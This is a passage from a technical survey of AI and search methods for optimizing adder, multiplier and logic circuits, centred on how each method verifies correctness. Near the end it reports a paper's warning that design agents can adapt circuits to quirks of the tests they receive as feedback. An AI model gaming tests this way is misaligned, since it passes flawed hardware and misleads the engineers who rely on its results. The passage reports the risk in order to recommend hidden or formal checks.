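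Zuo, Ouyang and Ma tested 8-bit and 16-bit multipliers, both with plain AND-gate partial products and with Booth encoding, which recodes one factor so that there are fewer rows to add. Their multipliers matched or beat the alternatives on nearly every measure. They report a maximum delay reduction of 13.4 per cent for designs optimized for speed, but the largest in their table is 10.6 per cent, for a 16-bit multiplier compared with the Wallace tree. That multiplier is also 6.9 per cent faster than the one produced by GOMIL, an earlier method based on integer programming, at almost the same area. When optimized for area, their 16-bit multiplier was only 0.6 per cent smaller than GOMIL's.

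Zuo, Ouyang and Ma report no equivalence check or functional simulation at either width. They rely on the legality of the trees and on EasyMAC, the separate program that generates the register-transfer code.

### Building the tree from nothing

*Scalable and Effective Arithmetic Tree Generation for Adder and Multiplier Designs* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method called ArithTree in the adder comparisons above. For multipliers, the agent builds the compressor tree as a single-player game, starting from only the partial products.

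Each move is made in the lowest column with more than two bits, and the agent chooses only between a full adder and a half adder. A fixed rule selects the bits with the lowest estimated delay as inputs. For a full adder, it connects the latest of the three bits to the carry input, where the path to the outputs is one gate shorter. The game ends when no column has more than two bits. In the 3-bit example, the agent makes one choice in column 2 and one in column 3, so there are four possible games. Choosing the full adder and then the half adder gives the second tree described above.

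No repair is necessary in this game because a column with more than two bits has enough inputs for either compressor, and carries only move left, so a finished column never gains more bits. But the agent has fewer choices. For instance, it can't put a half adder in column 1, which RL-MUL allows.

The agent learns by proximal policy optimization, which adjusts the probabilities of the moves in small steps. Its network takes as input the position of the current column, the estimated delays of the candidate bits and a few other numbers. Each half adder adds a penalty of 0.1. Unlike a full adder, which turns three bits into two, a half adder leaves the total number of bits unchanged, so using many half adders can lead to more compressors and a larger circuit. After the last move, the agent receives the negative of the measured delay as its reward.

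A second agent designs the prefix graph of the final adder by Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps a tree of the designs tried so far and explores the branches that have done well or been visited rarely. Lai and colleagues alternate between the two agents for three rounds, each with 900 steps on the compressor tree and 100 on the adder.

On its own, the second agent also produced a provably minimal design, which is rare. A theorem of Marc Snir's implies that the nodes and levels of an N-bit prefix graph total at least 2N − 2. The agent found a 128-bit graph with 10 levels and 244 nodes, which meets the bound exactly; the best earlier graph had 245 nodes. The new graph has the fewest nodes possible for 10 levels, but the resulting adder is not necessarily the smallest or fastest after synthesis.

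For multipliers of 8 to 64 bits, Lai and colleagues report up to 33 per cent less delay and 45 per cent less area than RL-MUL. However, they also changed the synthesis procedure and the way the register-transfer code is written, and their own figures suggest that this accounts for most of the gain. The table shows the versions they optimized for delay:

| Multiplier | 16-bit delay (ns) | 16-bit area (µm²) | 32-bit delay (ns) | 32-bit area (µm²) |
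|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-MUL | 1.133 | 2,271 | 2.015 | 8,767 |
| New compressor tree, old procedure | 1.128 | 2,259 | 1.944 | 8,788 |
| Synthesis tool's default | 0.891 | 2,499 | 1.075 | 10,637 |
| New compressor tree, new procedure | 0.739 | 2,551 | 0.996 | 11,329 |
| New tree and new final adder | 0.714 | 2,955 | 0.969 | 11,460 |

With the old procedure, the new compressor trees are only 0.5 per cent faster than RL-MUL's at 16 bits and 3.5 per cent faster at 32. The synthesis tool's default multiplier is a better baseline. Compared with it, the full method reduces delay by 20 per cent at 16 bits, with 18 per cent more area, and by 10 per cent at 32 bits, with 8 per cent more area. At 64 bits it reduces delay by 8 per cent and area by 6 per cent, a clear improvement but much smaller than the comparison with RL-MUL suggests.

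The preprint describes no functional check. According to the README of the public code, testbenches try each module on 100 random operations. Such a test would miss an error affecting one input pair in a thousand about nine times out of ten. The 8-bit multipliers could have been tested on every input pair, since there are only 65,536.

### Wires that are partly connected

Trial and error is slow because each trial requires a synthesis run. DOMAC instead uses gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. Xue, Ren and colleagues take the number of compressors in each column and stage from a classical tree and keep it fixed. The optimizer chooses which bit goes to which compressor input and which of several available cells implements each compressor. Neither choice affects the product. Bits in the same column have the same weight, so swapping them leaves V unchanged, and the alternative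 cells compute the same function at different speeds and sizes.

For one column and stage, a matrix M describes the wiring, with M[u,v] = 1 if bit u goes to input v and 0 otherwise. DOMAC lets the entries take any value between 0 and 1, as if they were probabilities. The expected arrival time of the signal at input v is then

AT(v) = Σᵤ M[u,v] · AT(u),

which changes smoothly with M. The choice of cell becomes a set of probabilities too, which gives an expected delay and an expected area. One obstacle remains, because a compressor's output has to wait for its latest input and the maximum function has sharp corners. DOMAC uses a smooth approximation instead, γ log Σ exp(xₖ/γ), where a smaller γ brings the result closer to the true maximum. The calculation now has the form of a neural network, with arrival times as the signals, the wiring as the weights and cell delays as the biases, so standard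 deep-learning software can optimize it.

The result is not yet a circuit, because a wire can't be 60 per cent connected. Rounding each bit to its favourite input doesn't work either. Suppose two bits have the weights

```
          input 1   input 2
bit 1       0.6       0.4
bit 2       0.7       0.3
```

If bit 1 has weights of 0.6 for input 1 and 0.4 for input 2, and bit 2 has weights of 0.7 and 0.3, rounding would connect both bits to input 1 and leave input 2 empty, which breaks the multiplier. DOMAC instead uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one assignment with the highest total weight. Here, that assignment connects bit 1 to input 2 and bit 2 to input 1, for a total of 1.1, compared with 0.9 for the alternative. DOMAC then picks the most probable cell for each compressor.

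This step always produces a legal tree, but the tree may not be a good one, because the optimizer computed delays for the blurred circuit. A penalty during training pushes the columns of M, like its rows, to sum to 1, which leaves less to round. Xue, Ren and colleagues report multipliers and multiply-accumulate units up to 6.5 per cent faster and 25 per cent smaller than commercial designs. The symmetry of addition justifies the rewiring at any bit width, but it doesn't show that the program that writes out the netlist is correct. Arnold and colleagues cite another paper in this line of work, *High-Performance Arithmetic Circuit Optimization via Differentiable Architecture Search*.

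### Trees drawn by a diffusion model

Xue, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AC-Refiner*, treat a multiplier as a picture. They write the number of compressors of each type, column and stage in binary, and represent each bit as −1 or +1. Their diffusion model, unlike SteerGenSE's, starts from pure noise instead of a partly damaged design. A second network predicts the cost of a tree, and its gradient steers each step towards a chosen target:

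xₜ₋₁ = S(xₜ) − s · ∇L(y*, f(x̂₀)).

Here S is the ordinary noise-removing step, x̂₀ is the model's current estimate of the finished tree, f(x̂₀) is the predicted cost of that tree, y* is the target and L measures the distance between f(x̂₀) and y*. The factor s sets the steering strength. Steering too weakly produces trees that resemble the training data, while steering too strongly ruins the trees' structure. To allow strong steering, AC-Refiner puts some of the noise back and repeats each step 25 times.

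The signs of the finished picture give whole numbers of compressors, but these may break the counting rules. A column may have too few inputs for its compressors, or end with more than two bits. The repair program lists all these errors and tries a set of local edits for one of them. An edit can add or delete a half adder, convert a full adder to a half adder or the reverse, or change the number of carries from the column to the right. The program keeps the edit that leaves the fewest errors overall. If no edit reduces the number of errors, it accepts the least harmful one and continues.

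This process is not guaranteed to end, so it depends on starting from a nearly legal tree. AC-Refiner's trees need an average of seven edits at 64 bits and at most two at smaller widths. Xue, Li and colleagues also tried a variational autoencoder, the kind of network behind CircuitVAE. Its trees needed 26 edits at 8 bits and 3,757 at 16. They give no figure for 32 or 64 bits, and the limit was 5,000 edits. CircuitVAE avoids this problem with adders because a single pass can repair any prefix graph.

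With 3,000 synthesis runs for each learned method, AC-Refiner produces multipliers with up to 15 per cent less delay and 10 per cent less area than those of Lai and colleagues. The advantage is smaller in systolic arrays, the grids of multiply-accumulate units in AI chips. The area-delay product falls by 8 per cent in 16-bit arrays that balance speed and size, but delay falls by only 0.4 per cent in 8-bit arrays built for speed.

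AC-Refiner has the best evidence of correctness among these systems. Xue, Li and colleagues converted every multiplier, including those from the competing methods, into an and-inverter graph and proved it correct with RevSCA-2.0. This program is made for multipliers, which are unusually hard for general equivalence checkers. They don't list the bit widths they verified. The proofs apply to the register-transfer code before synthesis, but the area and delay figures describe the synthesized circuits, so an error in the synthesis tool would go undetected.

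### When the inputs have a different code

These multipliers all compute the same function of their input bits. In *GENIAL*, Bouvier, Amaudruz and colleagues (2025) change that function by searching for a better way to encode the numbers in binary. Much of a chip's power goes into switching wires between 0 and 1, and the values in neural networks cluster around zero. Two's complement, the usual code for signed integers, suits such values poorly because a step from 0 (0000 in four bits) to −1 (1111) flips every bit. Sign-magnitude code writes −1 as 1001, so the same step flips only two bits.

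A 4-bit code assigns the 16 patterns to the values from −8 to 7, which allows 16!, or about 2 × 10^13, codes. GENIAL trains a network to predict the power or switching activity of the multiplier for a given code. It then freezes the network and adjusts the code by gradient descent to lower the prediction. The result is again a table of fractions, and some of its rows don't settle on a pattern. The multiplier can't distinguish values that share a pattern, so a last step gives each unsettled value the nearest pattern that is still free.

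Let E(a) be the pattern for the value a, and T the ordinary 8-bit two's complement code, which GENIAL keeps for the output. A circuit g is correct if

g(E(a), E(b)) = T(a × b) for all a and b from −8 to 7.

The required function therefore depends on E. Suppose a code is two's complement with the patterns for 2 and 3 swapped. The inputs 0010 and 0010 then mean 3 × 3, so a correct circuit outputs 9. An ordinary multiplier outputs 4 for the same bits, so an equivalence check against it would reject the correct circuit.

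One suitable reference for an equivalence check is a table of all 256 products in the new encoding. GENIAL generates such a table as the register-transfer code for each design, and the synthesis tool turns it into gates. Bouvier and colleagues simulated their circuits on 20,000 random operand pairs to measure power and switching, but they report no equivalence check. Comparing the final gates with the table on all 256 operand pairs would have taken almost no time.

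Another option is to put an encoder, a small circuit that converts two's complement into the new code, in front of each input and compare the whole circuit with an ordinary multiplier. This would also check the encoders, which affect power use. GENIAL's best code reduces switching activity from 321 to 263 units, or 18 per cent, compared with a two's complement multiplier built from a table in the same way. The reduction is 8 per cent compared with a hand-written two's complement multiplier, and a variant of sign-magnitude code has even lower activity, at 235 units. Each encoder adds about 38 units, so two of them add more switching than the new code removes unless the chip converts each number once and multiplies it many times.

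Bouvier and colleagues suggest storing a neural network's weights in the new code, so the chip would not have to convert them. The software that writes the weights would then have to use the same table E as the multiplier. With a different table, the products would be wrong even though the circuit had passed its equivalence check.

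## Shrinking general logic netlists with neural networks and search

The adders and multipliers above stay correct because every permitted change follows a rule of arithmetic. Much of the logic on a chip, such as the circuits that decode instructions, has no such rule. An optimizer for general netlists can still use only rewriting steps that preserve a circuit's function, whatever that function is. Otherwise it has to check its circuits against a truth table or with a SAT solver.

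### Learning the order of the passes

A synthesis program such as ABC has a set of passes that each go through the circuit and replace small groups of gates with better ones that compute the same function. In an and-inverter graph, (a AND b) OR (a AND c) takes three gates, while a AND (b OR c) takes two. The replacement saves nothing if another part of the circuit also needs a AND b, because that gate has to stay. But if a different pass first rebuilds that part without a AND b, the same replacement saves a gate.

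The best order of the passes depends on the circuit, but engineers often run a fixed recipe, such as ABC's resyn2. With nine passes to choose from, there are 9^20, or about 10^19, different sequences of 20 passes.

Several groups have written programs that learn to choose the sequence. DRiLLS, by Hosny and colleagues (2020), uses a reinforcement-learning agent that picks one pass at a time. FlowTune treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a program divides its attempts between options of unknown value and shifts towards those that have worked well. CB-EVO (2025) combines evolutionary search with a contextual bandit, which also takes the current situation into account. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe their program's evolutionary loop in *AI-Assisted AIG Optimization for IWLS 2026 Programming Contest*. The program mutates a pool of circuits by running synthesis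 tools on them, keeps the results on the Pareto front and repeats until the search converges.

In *Towards Next-Generation Logic Synthesis* (2024), Wang, Wang and colleagues gave a reinforcement-learning agent nine of these passes to choose from. At each step the agent receives a description of the circuit and chooses a pass and its settings, and ABC returns the changed circuit. Such an agent tends to get stuck on a mediocre sequence of passes. They therefore reset it from time to time, keeping only the part of its network that reads the circuit, and restart it from the best circuit found so far. The agent runs inside an evolutionary algorithm that maintains a pool of different circuits.

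As long as the passes have no bugs, a bad choice of pass can leave the circuit too large but not wrong, so the agent doesn't have to learn anything about correctness. In mockturtle, an open-source synthesis library, Tang and colleagues had to fix bugs that produced non-equivalent circuits.

### Generating a circuit symbol by symbol

A neural network that writes a circuit from scratch isn't tied to the structure of an existing one, but it makes mistakes. The error rates of 16 to 70 per cent mentioned at the beginning come from two papers by Schmitt and colleagues. Their 2021 networks violated the specification in 20 to 70 per cent of cases, and pre-trained language models lowered this to 16 to 65 per cent in 2023. For a closer comparison with Circuit Transformer, Li and colleagues trained two ordinary transformers on the same task and data. These got 4 to 5 per cent of random circuits wrong,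 and 8 to 11 per cent of pieces cut from contest benchmark circuits.

Circuit Transformer starts with a single unknown node at the output. Each new symbol replaces one unknown node with an input, an inverted input, an AND gate or a NAND gate (an AND followed by an inverter). Each new gate has two unknown nodes as its inputs. For a function of n inputs, the network chooses among 2n + 2 symbols.

The program evaluates the unfinished circuit with three values, 0, 1 and U for unknown. 0 AND U is 0, because the unknown can't change the result, while 1 AND U is U. The circuit passes if, in every row of the truth table, its output is either correct or U. Before each step, the program tries every symbol and masks those that would make the circuit fail.

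Take the XOR of a and b, whose outputs for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 0, 1, 1 and 0. The network could write it like this:

| Step | Symbol | Position | Output after the step | Inputs the mask allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AND | output | U U U U | none |
| 2 | NAND | left of the AND | U U U U | none |
| 3 | a | left of the first NAND | U U U U | a, NOT a, b, NOT b |
| 4 | b | right of the first NAND | U U U 0 | b, NOT a |
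| 5 | NAND | right of the AND | U U U 0 | none |
| 6 | NOT a | left of the second NAND | U U 1 0 | NOT a, NOT b |
| 7 | NOT b | right of the second NAND | 0 1 1 0 | NOT b |

At step 4, for instance, the mask blocks a second a. The first NAND would then compute NOT a, which is 0 for the input 10, and the whole circuit would have to output 0 where XOR needs a 1. The finished circuit has three gates, as many as the XOR described at the beginning.

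AND and NAND are allowed at every step because a gate with two unknown inputs outputs U (unknown). Each unknown occurs only once in the circuit, so a row that still shows U can become either 0 or 1. The network therefore never has to backtrack, but it could keep adding gates forever, so the program stops it at 200 symbols.

A gate that feeds two others has to appear twice in this notation. The program removes the duplicates by merging gates with identical truth tables.

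Li and colleagues trained the network on random circuits with eight inputs and two outputs, using resyn2's results as the target outputs. They tested it on 10,240 new random circuits with an average of 25.8 gates. The network reduced the average to 14.8 gates, compared with 14.6 for resyn2. None of its finished circuits was wrong, but 1.1 per cent of attempts hit the length limit before finishing. Without the mask, 2.6 per cent of the circuits were wrong.

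When Li and colleagues added a Monte Carlo tree search with 100 trials per circuit, the network's average fell to 13.7 gates, 6 per cent below that of resyn2, whose results it had been trained on. On pieces of the benchmark circuits, the advantage was only 0.5 per cent, and the search took about 270 times as long as resyn2.

### From small windows to whole circuits

The mask requires a complete truth table. For each new symbol, the program evaluates all n inputs and their n inverted forms on 2^n rows, and repeats this for every level between the new node and the output. That is 4,096 values per level with eight inputs, 2.1 million with 16, and about 2.7 × 10^11 with 32.

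With eight inputs, the mask takes only 6 per cent of the running time, and the length of the symbol sequence is a greater limitation. Because of the repeated gates, a network trained on a consumer computer can handle only about 30 gates.

*Logic Synthesis with Generative Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies Circuit Transformer to larger circuits by replacing one window at a time. A window is a group of gates that together take at most eight inputs, and only its output gates feed the rest of the circuit. If each replacement preserves the function of the whole circuit, so does any sequence of them.

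The new window can differ from the old one on input combinations that never occur. Suppose a window receives g = a AND b and h = a OR b, and outputs g XOR h. The combination g = 1, h = 0 never occurs, so the single gate h AND NOT g can replace the three gates of the XOR. To find these combinations, the program needs the truth table of the entire circuit, which again doubles in size with every added input.

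The search also counts only the gates that a replacement adds to the circuit. If a gate in the replacement computes the same function as a gate elsewhere in the circuit, the existing gate can be reused instead of adding a new one. A replacement can therefore shrink the whole circuit even if it has more gates than the window it replaces.

On 22 benchmark circuits with 12 to 95 gates, this method removed an average of 30 per cent of the gates, compared with 15 per cent for ABC's standard rewriting pass and 21 per cent for an earlier window method that optimizes each window with resyn2. But the neural method took almost ten hours on one circuit of 66 gates, while ABC's pass took a hundredth of a second on each circuit. One could try a very large number of pass sequences in the time the neural method took. All the resulting circuits passed ABC's equivalence check, which guards against bugs in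 the code for masking, merging and replacement.

### Circuits from truth tables: the IWLS contests

The International Workshop on Logic & Synthesis (IWLS) holds a yearly programming contest. In 2022 and 2023, teams received only truth tables and competed to produce the smallest correct circuits. A team from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, won in 2022 with a learned ordering of passes.

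Google DeepMind won in 2023 by training circuits like neural networks, according to Wang and colleagues. Each neuron is a gate, with a AND b computed as a · b and NOT a as 1 − a. The wires start out partly connected, as in DOMAC, the multiplier optimizer described above. Gradient descent adjusts them until the outputs match the truth table, and the program then keeps the strongest wire at each input.

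In DOMAC every legal rounding gives a correct multiplier, but here the wires determine the function, so the rounded circuit may be wrong. DeepMind had not published its method in full, and Wang and colleagues rebuilt it for their experiments. Their version generated only 2 of 16 test circuits correctly, and its accuracy varied by up to 14.5 percentage points depending on the random starting values. DeepMind's version may well have worked better.

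Wang and colleagues found three causes. The network took too many shortcuts past its deeper layers, its rectangular shape didn't suit circuits, which are wide near the inputs and narrow towards the outputs, and a few rows of the truth table were much harder to learn than the rest. Their own network, T-Net, penalizes long shortcuts, has a roughly triangular shape and gives hard rows more weight. It also splits large truth tables with Shannon's decomposition,

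f = (x AND f₁) OR (NOT x AND f₀),

where f₁ and f₀ are the functions that remain when x is fixed at 1 and at 0. T-Net learns both at once as separate outputs, so the table has half as many rows and the two halves can share gates.

T-Net generated most of the 18 test functions perfectly. In one of the others, a single output bit out of 12,288 was wrong. Even one wrong bit is a failure for a circuit, though this accuracy would be excellent in ordinary machine learning, so a separate repair step corrects the wrong bits.

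After optimization, T-Net's circuits averaged 83.3 gates, 5.4 per cent fewer than DeepMind's contest entries for the same functions. Most of the reduction during optimization came from the search over passes, since the circuits averaged 263 gates when first generated and still averaged 230 after resyn2.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Graph Structured Programs for Circuit Generation with Large Language Models*, rely on repair from the start. A language model recombines and changes circuits written as short programs, and the system corrects each one with two extra pieces of logic:

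F = (G OR A) AND B.

Here F is the required function and G is the function the model produced. A adds the missing 1s, and B removes the incorrect 1s. The faulty carry from the first section, x1 AND (x2 OR x3), is wrong only for the input 0, 1, 1. Setting A = x2 AND x3 and B = 1 corrects it.

Conventional synthesis can always build A and B from the truth table, so even a useless attempt leads to a correct circuit, though probably a large one. Before the repair, the system tries keeping only the first few lines of the program, since these may need less correction. Bai and colleagues report circuits that are 6.74 per cent smaller on average than those of earlier methods, for functions with up to 16 inputs.

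The 2024 contest used the same 100 functions as the 2023 one. Averkov and colleagues won it with Cirbo, cutting the size of the best 2023 circuits by 12 per cent on average. The savings varied enormously, as this selection for circuits with arbitrary two-input gates shows:

| Function | Best size in 2023 | Cirbo's size in 2024 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of a division | 1,158 | 190 | 84% |
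| Square | 1,284 | 324 | 75% |
| Quotient of a division | 306 | 142 | 54% |
| Square root | 226 | 136 | 40% |
| Majority of 15 bits | 68 | 48 | 29% |
| Neuron of a neural network | 644 | 587 | 9% |
| Espresso benchmark | 1,381 | 1,339 | 3% |

The large savings came from knowing what function the circuit computed. For division, Averkov and colleagues built a circuit for long division, in which one block both compares and subtracts two numbers, and then minimized it. They did not know the structure of the neurons, and they shrank only about half of the neuron circuits. Of five examples they list, four shrank by only about 1 per cent.

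To minimize a circuit, Cirbo uses a SAT solver to search for a smaller one, not to check equivalence. It turns the statement "some circuit with r gates computes this function" into a logical formula whose variables describe the type and wiring of each gate. A solution to the formula describes such a circuit, and if the solver proves that there is no solution, r gates are too few. This works directly only for small functions, so Cirbo applies it to larger circuits one small part at a time. For example, a circuit that adds five bits with two full adders and a half adder has 12 gates, and Cirbo reduces it to 11.

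Contestants have since put more effort into identifying the functions, of which the 2025 contest had 200. *IWLS 2025 Competition on Boolean Circuit Synthesis* describes how the third-placed team plotted each output as a picture. The team split the input bits into two numbers, used them as coordinates and coloured each point by the output. For some functions, the pattern revealed the rule. For the rest, the team ran ABC repeatedly, in one case making more than 4,500 calls before it found an improvement.

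In 2026, Tang and colleagues used AI agents to identify functions from their truth tables. An agent proposes a high-level description of a table and gets it back if an equivalence check finds a mismatch. The agents identified 16-bit floating-point versions of functions such as the sine, logarithm and cube root, along with small multipliers and dividers.

Other agents then write the same function in different ways. For the sine, one version led to a circuit with 174,563 gates and a longest path of 114 gates, while another led to one with 46,265 gates and a longest path of 29. Optimization passes, which mostly make local changes, would have had trouble turning the first circuit into the second.

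### Evolution with a SAT solver, and circuits that may be slightly wrong

None of the truth-table functions above has more than 16 inputs. Zdenek Vasicek and Lukas Sekanina of Brno University of Technology avoided this limit in 2011 by putting a SAT solver into an evolutionary search. Their method starts from a correct circuit and stores it as a list of numbers that give the type and input wires of each gate. The program copies the list, changes a few numbers at random and uses the solver to check whether the new circuit is still equivalent. If it is equivalent and no larger, the program keeps the copy.

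Most random changes break the circuit, so the solver spends much of its time finding counterexamples, which is often easier than proving equivalence. Copies of equal size are also useful, because a series of neutral changes can lead to a smaller circuit that no single change would reach. If a proof takes too long, the program has to reject the copy, even if it may be correct.

The same search can produce approximate circuits, which save area or power by making small errors. These suit uses such as image processing, where a slightly wrong number may go unnoticed. The specification then becomes a bound on the error,

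|N(f(x)) − N(g(x))| ≤ ε for all x in {0,1}^n,

where N reads the output bits as a number. With ε = 0 this is ordinary equivalence. For a larger ε, the miter subtracts the two results and outputs 1 when they differ by more than ε, and the SAT solver tries to prove that this never happens. A bound on the average error is harder to check, because the solver looks for a single bad input and an average depends on all of them.

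For example, the lowest column of an adder normally computes the sum digit a₀ XOR b₀ and the carry a₀ AND b₀. An approximate adder can output a₀ OR b₀ instead and drop the carry. The result is too small by 1 if both bits are 1, and exact otherwise. The adder therefore satisfies the bound ε = 1 at any width.

The proof covers only a single addition. If the adder keeps a running total, the lowest bit becomes 1 when the first odd number is added and then stays 1. After that, every odd number makes the total too low by another 1. After 1,000 random numbers, the total is about 500 too low, even though every addition was within the bound.

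## Language models that rewrite circuit code

The optimizers described so far change a circuit through a fixed set of moves, write it gate by gate under a mask, or compare it with a truth table. Language models usually work one level higher, editing register-transfer code as ordinary text. These edits can replace a whole algorithm, which a series of gate-level passes is unlikely to do. But they aren't guaranteed to preserve the circuit's function, so correctness depends entirely on the check that follows.

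### Why free edits are unsafe

Even familiar rules of arithmetic can fail in register-transfer code, because every signal has a fixed width. Prefix adders are safe because their carry operation is associative. Ordinary addition is associative too, yet Coward, Drane and Constantinides (2024), in *ROVER*, show that regrouping a sum can change what a circuit computes. Here A, B and C are 8-bit numbers:

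```
// version 1
wire [7:0] t = A + B;    // 8 bits, the carry is lost
wire [9:0] y = t + C;

// version 2
wire [8:0] t = B + C;    // 9 bits, the carry is kept
wire [9:0] y = A + t;
```

For A = 200, B = 100 and C = 1, version 2 gives the correct sum of 301. In version 1, t is 300 − 256 = 44, so y is 45. If t had nine bits in version 1 as well, the two would be equivalent.

The wrong version also needs slightly less hardware because it drops a bit, so an optimizer that rewards small circuits will select it unless a check rejects it. Random tests would catch this error quickly, since A + B overflows for about half of all input pairs. But tests can easily miss an edit that saves area by dropping the logic for a very rare case.

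*POET* (2026) reports how often language models break a circuit when they rewrite it. When a model was given only a design and a request to improve it, 11 of 40 designs came out wrong. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced this to 7, and an evolutionary system called REvolution reduced it to 4. Most of the failures were in complex arithmetic and in circuits with registers. POET itself got all 40 right according to differential testing, which compares the outputs of the old and new designs on a set of test inputs but does not prove that the designs are equivalent.

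### AlphaEvolve and Google's TPU

The best-known edit of this kind changed a circuit in the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's chip for AI computations. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the general coding agent from Google DeepMind that made it. Two Gemini models propose changes to a program, an evaluation function supplied by the user scores each new version, and the models base further proposals on the better versions. The group also used the agent on software.

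The circuit is part of the unit that multiplies matrices, and engineers had already optimized its Verilog code heavily. AlphaEvolve had to reduce the circuit's area and power without changing its function, and it found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. Google hasn't published the code, but multiplying two 4-bit numbers shows how such bits can arise. The product is at most 225, which fits into eight bits. If the code reserves nine, the ninth is always 0 and can be removed, but removing the eighth as well would make some products wrong.

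Novikov and colleagues write that any final proposal had to pass "robust verification methods", which they don't name, and that TPU designers validated the change. They also report that synthesis tools used later in the design process independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip would probably have been just as small without AlphaEvolve. The edit did show that a language model could correctly improve expert code that was going into a real chip, in a language that the engineers could read and review.

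A year later, in May 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the agent was in wider use, as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described one of its circuits as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the silicon. This is probably a different circuit, since the description doesn't sound like the removal of a few spare bits. Google doesn't describe the circuit, give figures for its area or power, or explain how anyone checked it. Chip companies verify their designs extensively before manufacture, so the process may well have included a formal equivalence check, but outsiders can't confirm this.

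### RTLScout's four phases

Arnold and colleagues' RTLScout is much better documented. Its main test case is the multiplier for 16-bit floating-point numbers from the first section. Each number has a sign bit, 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits. The circuit must follow the full IEEE 754 standard, including rounding, infinities and subnormals (very small numbers stored in a special format). The starting design has an area of 116 square micrometres and a delay of 1,530 picoseconds.

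In the first phase, a language model (GLM 5.2) rewrites the design. It writes in Spire, a hardware language embedded in Python that Arnold and colleagues developed for this purpose, and a program converts the result to Verilog. After each edit, the model can request an evaluation, which returns any errors, the area, the delay and the slowest path. A run has 30 steps. The best designs go into a small pool, and later runs may start from one of them. A separate call to the model gives later runs a summary of what worked and what failed. Some campaigns reward low area, some low delay, and some a low area-delay product.

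The second phase works the same way, except that the model can also mark parts of the code for gate-level optimization by ABC. For example, it can request the smallest possible version of a part that isn't on the slowest path, where some extra delay does no harm.

In the third phase, a program that uses no language model replaces the multiplier for the fractions and the adder for the exponents with standard designs from a library. It tries five ways of adding up the partial products, six final adders, two kinds of full adder and three delay targets, or 180 combinations for each design. In the earlier phases, the model is instructed to write these operations as `*` and `+`, because it would easily make mistakes in the carry logic.

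In the fourth phase, ABC runs on the 14 best designs again with far more computing time. Each design gets 50 randomized runs of 20 minutes.

Arnold and colleagues also ran the phases in other combinations:

| Phases used | Smallest area (µm²) | Shortest delay (ps) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting design) | 116 | 1,530 |
| 3 | 109 | 1,339 |
| 1 and 3 | 98 | 1,083 |
| 1 and 2 | 86 | 1,073 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 81 | 949 |
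| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 77 | 949 |
| 4 only, with equal computing time | 89 | 1,000 |

The full method reduces area by 34 per cent, to 77 square micrometres, in one multiplier and delay by 38 per cent, to 949 picoseconds, in another. The resulting Pareto front is better throughout than a published multiplier that a commercial tool synthesized for the same cell library.

The language model's contribution looks smaller when the full method is compared with ABC alone (last row of the table). Run on the unmodified starting design for about $10, ABC saves 27 of the 39 square micrometres and 530 of the 581 picoseconds. The full method costs $65, saves another 12 square micrometres and 51 picoseconds, and offers a wider choice of trade-offs.

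Rewriting mattered more in a larger circuit that computes dot products of 16 pairs of numbers in the posit format, an alternative to ordinary floating point. The full method cut the delay of the version without registers from 5,307 to 3,351 picoseconds. ABC alone reduced the area but increased the delay slightly, to 5,518 picoseconds.

### A check that weakens with size

Only the first kind of change, free rewriting by the model, comes with no guarantee that the circuit's function is preserved. ABC's passes preserve the function if they have no bugs, and any correct multiplier from the library can replace any other. RTLScout still tests the whole design after every edit, because the model continues to rewrite code in the second phase.

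The 16-bit multiplier goes through the two layers of checking described in the first section. The search tests 18.9 million input pairs, or one in every 228 possible pairs. The model receives the number of failed comparisons, which helps it find the mistake. One design in the paper failed 4,185 comparisons, and the program rejected it even though it was right on 99.98 per cent of the tested pairs.

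The second layer, exhaustive simulation, runs on the final gates, after the mapping to factory cells, so it would also detect errors introduced by ABC or the synthesis tool. AC-Refiner's formal proofs check multipliers only before synthesis. Verification took 10.3 hours on one processor core and cost $0.41, or 0.6 per cent of the total.

Exhaustive simulation stops being practical soon after this size, so Arnold and colleagues checked their other designs differently:

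| Design | Check during the search | Check of the reported designs |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating-point multiplier | 18.9 million selected pairs | all 2^32 pairs |
| 32-bit floating-point adder | 16 million selected pairs | no further check reported |
| Posit dot-product unit | 2 million selected and random inputs | no further check reported |
| 12 small benchmark designs | at least 10,000 inputs | formal equivalence check |
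| 2 benchmark designs with 32-bit multipliers | at least 10,000 inputs | 1 million simulated inputs |

The tests of the 32-bit adder cover about one input pair in a trillion, though Arnold and colleagues chose many of the pairs to exercise difficult cases. However, the adder's area fell by 30 per cent, from 145 to 101 square micrometres, and nobody has shown that all the removed logic was unnecessary.

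Size alone doesn't decide which check is possible. Among the small benchmarks, Arnold and colleagues went back to simulation only for the two with 32-bit multipliers, the kind of circuit that general equivalence checkers struggle with.

A weak final check is a greater risk when the optimizer has seen the tests. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026) warns that agents can adapt a design to quirks in the tests they receive as feedback, and that existing benchmarks mostly can't detect this. It recommends giving the agent useful feedback during the search but deciding the final score with hidden tests, an independent reference model or a formal equivalence check. RTLScout's 16-bit multiplier meets this standard. The only published evidence that the 32-bit adder is correct comes from the same tests that guided the search.

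### Rewriting by proved rules

ROVER, by Coward and colleagues at Intel and Imperial College London, also rewrites register-transfer code, but only by applying about three dozen rules. Some are basic arithmetic identities, such as a × b + a × c = a × (b + c). Others are techniques that Intel's engineers habitually use, such as moving a shift past a multiplication so that a smaller multiplier is enough.

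ROVER stores the results in an e-graph, the structure that PrefixAgent's developers used to find good examples. Applying a rule adds a new expression and keeps the old one. Keeping both helps because the best rewrites often begin with a step that makes the circuit larger, and because one rewrite can otherwise block another. Once no rule adds anything new, or ROVER reaches a limit, it selects the version with the smallest estimated area.

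Most of the rules are valid only for certain bit widths and signs, as the regrouped sum above shows. ROVER learns these conditions automatically. For that sum, with A, B and C of equal width, it tries every combination of three widths from 1 to 8 bits and two choices of sign, which gives

8³ × 2² = 2,048 cases.

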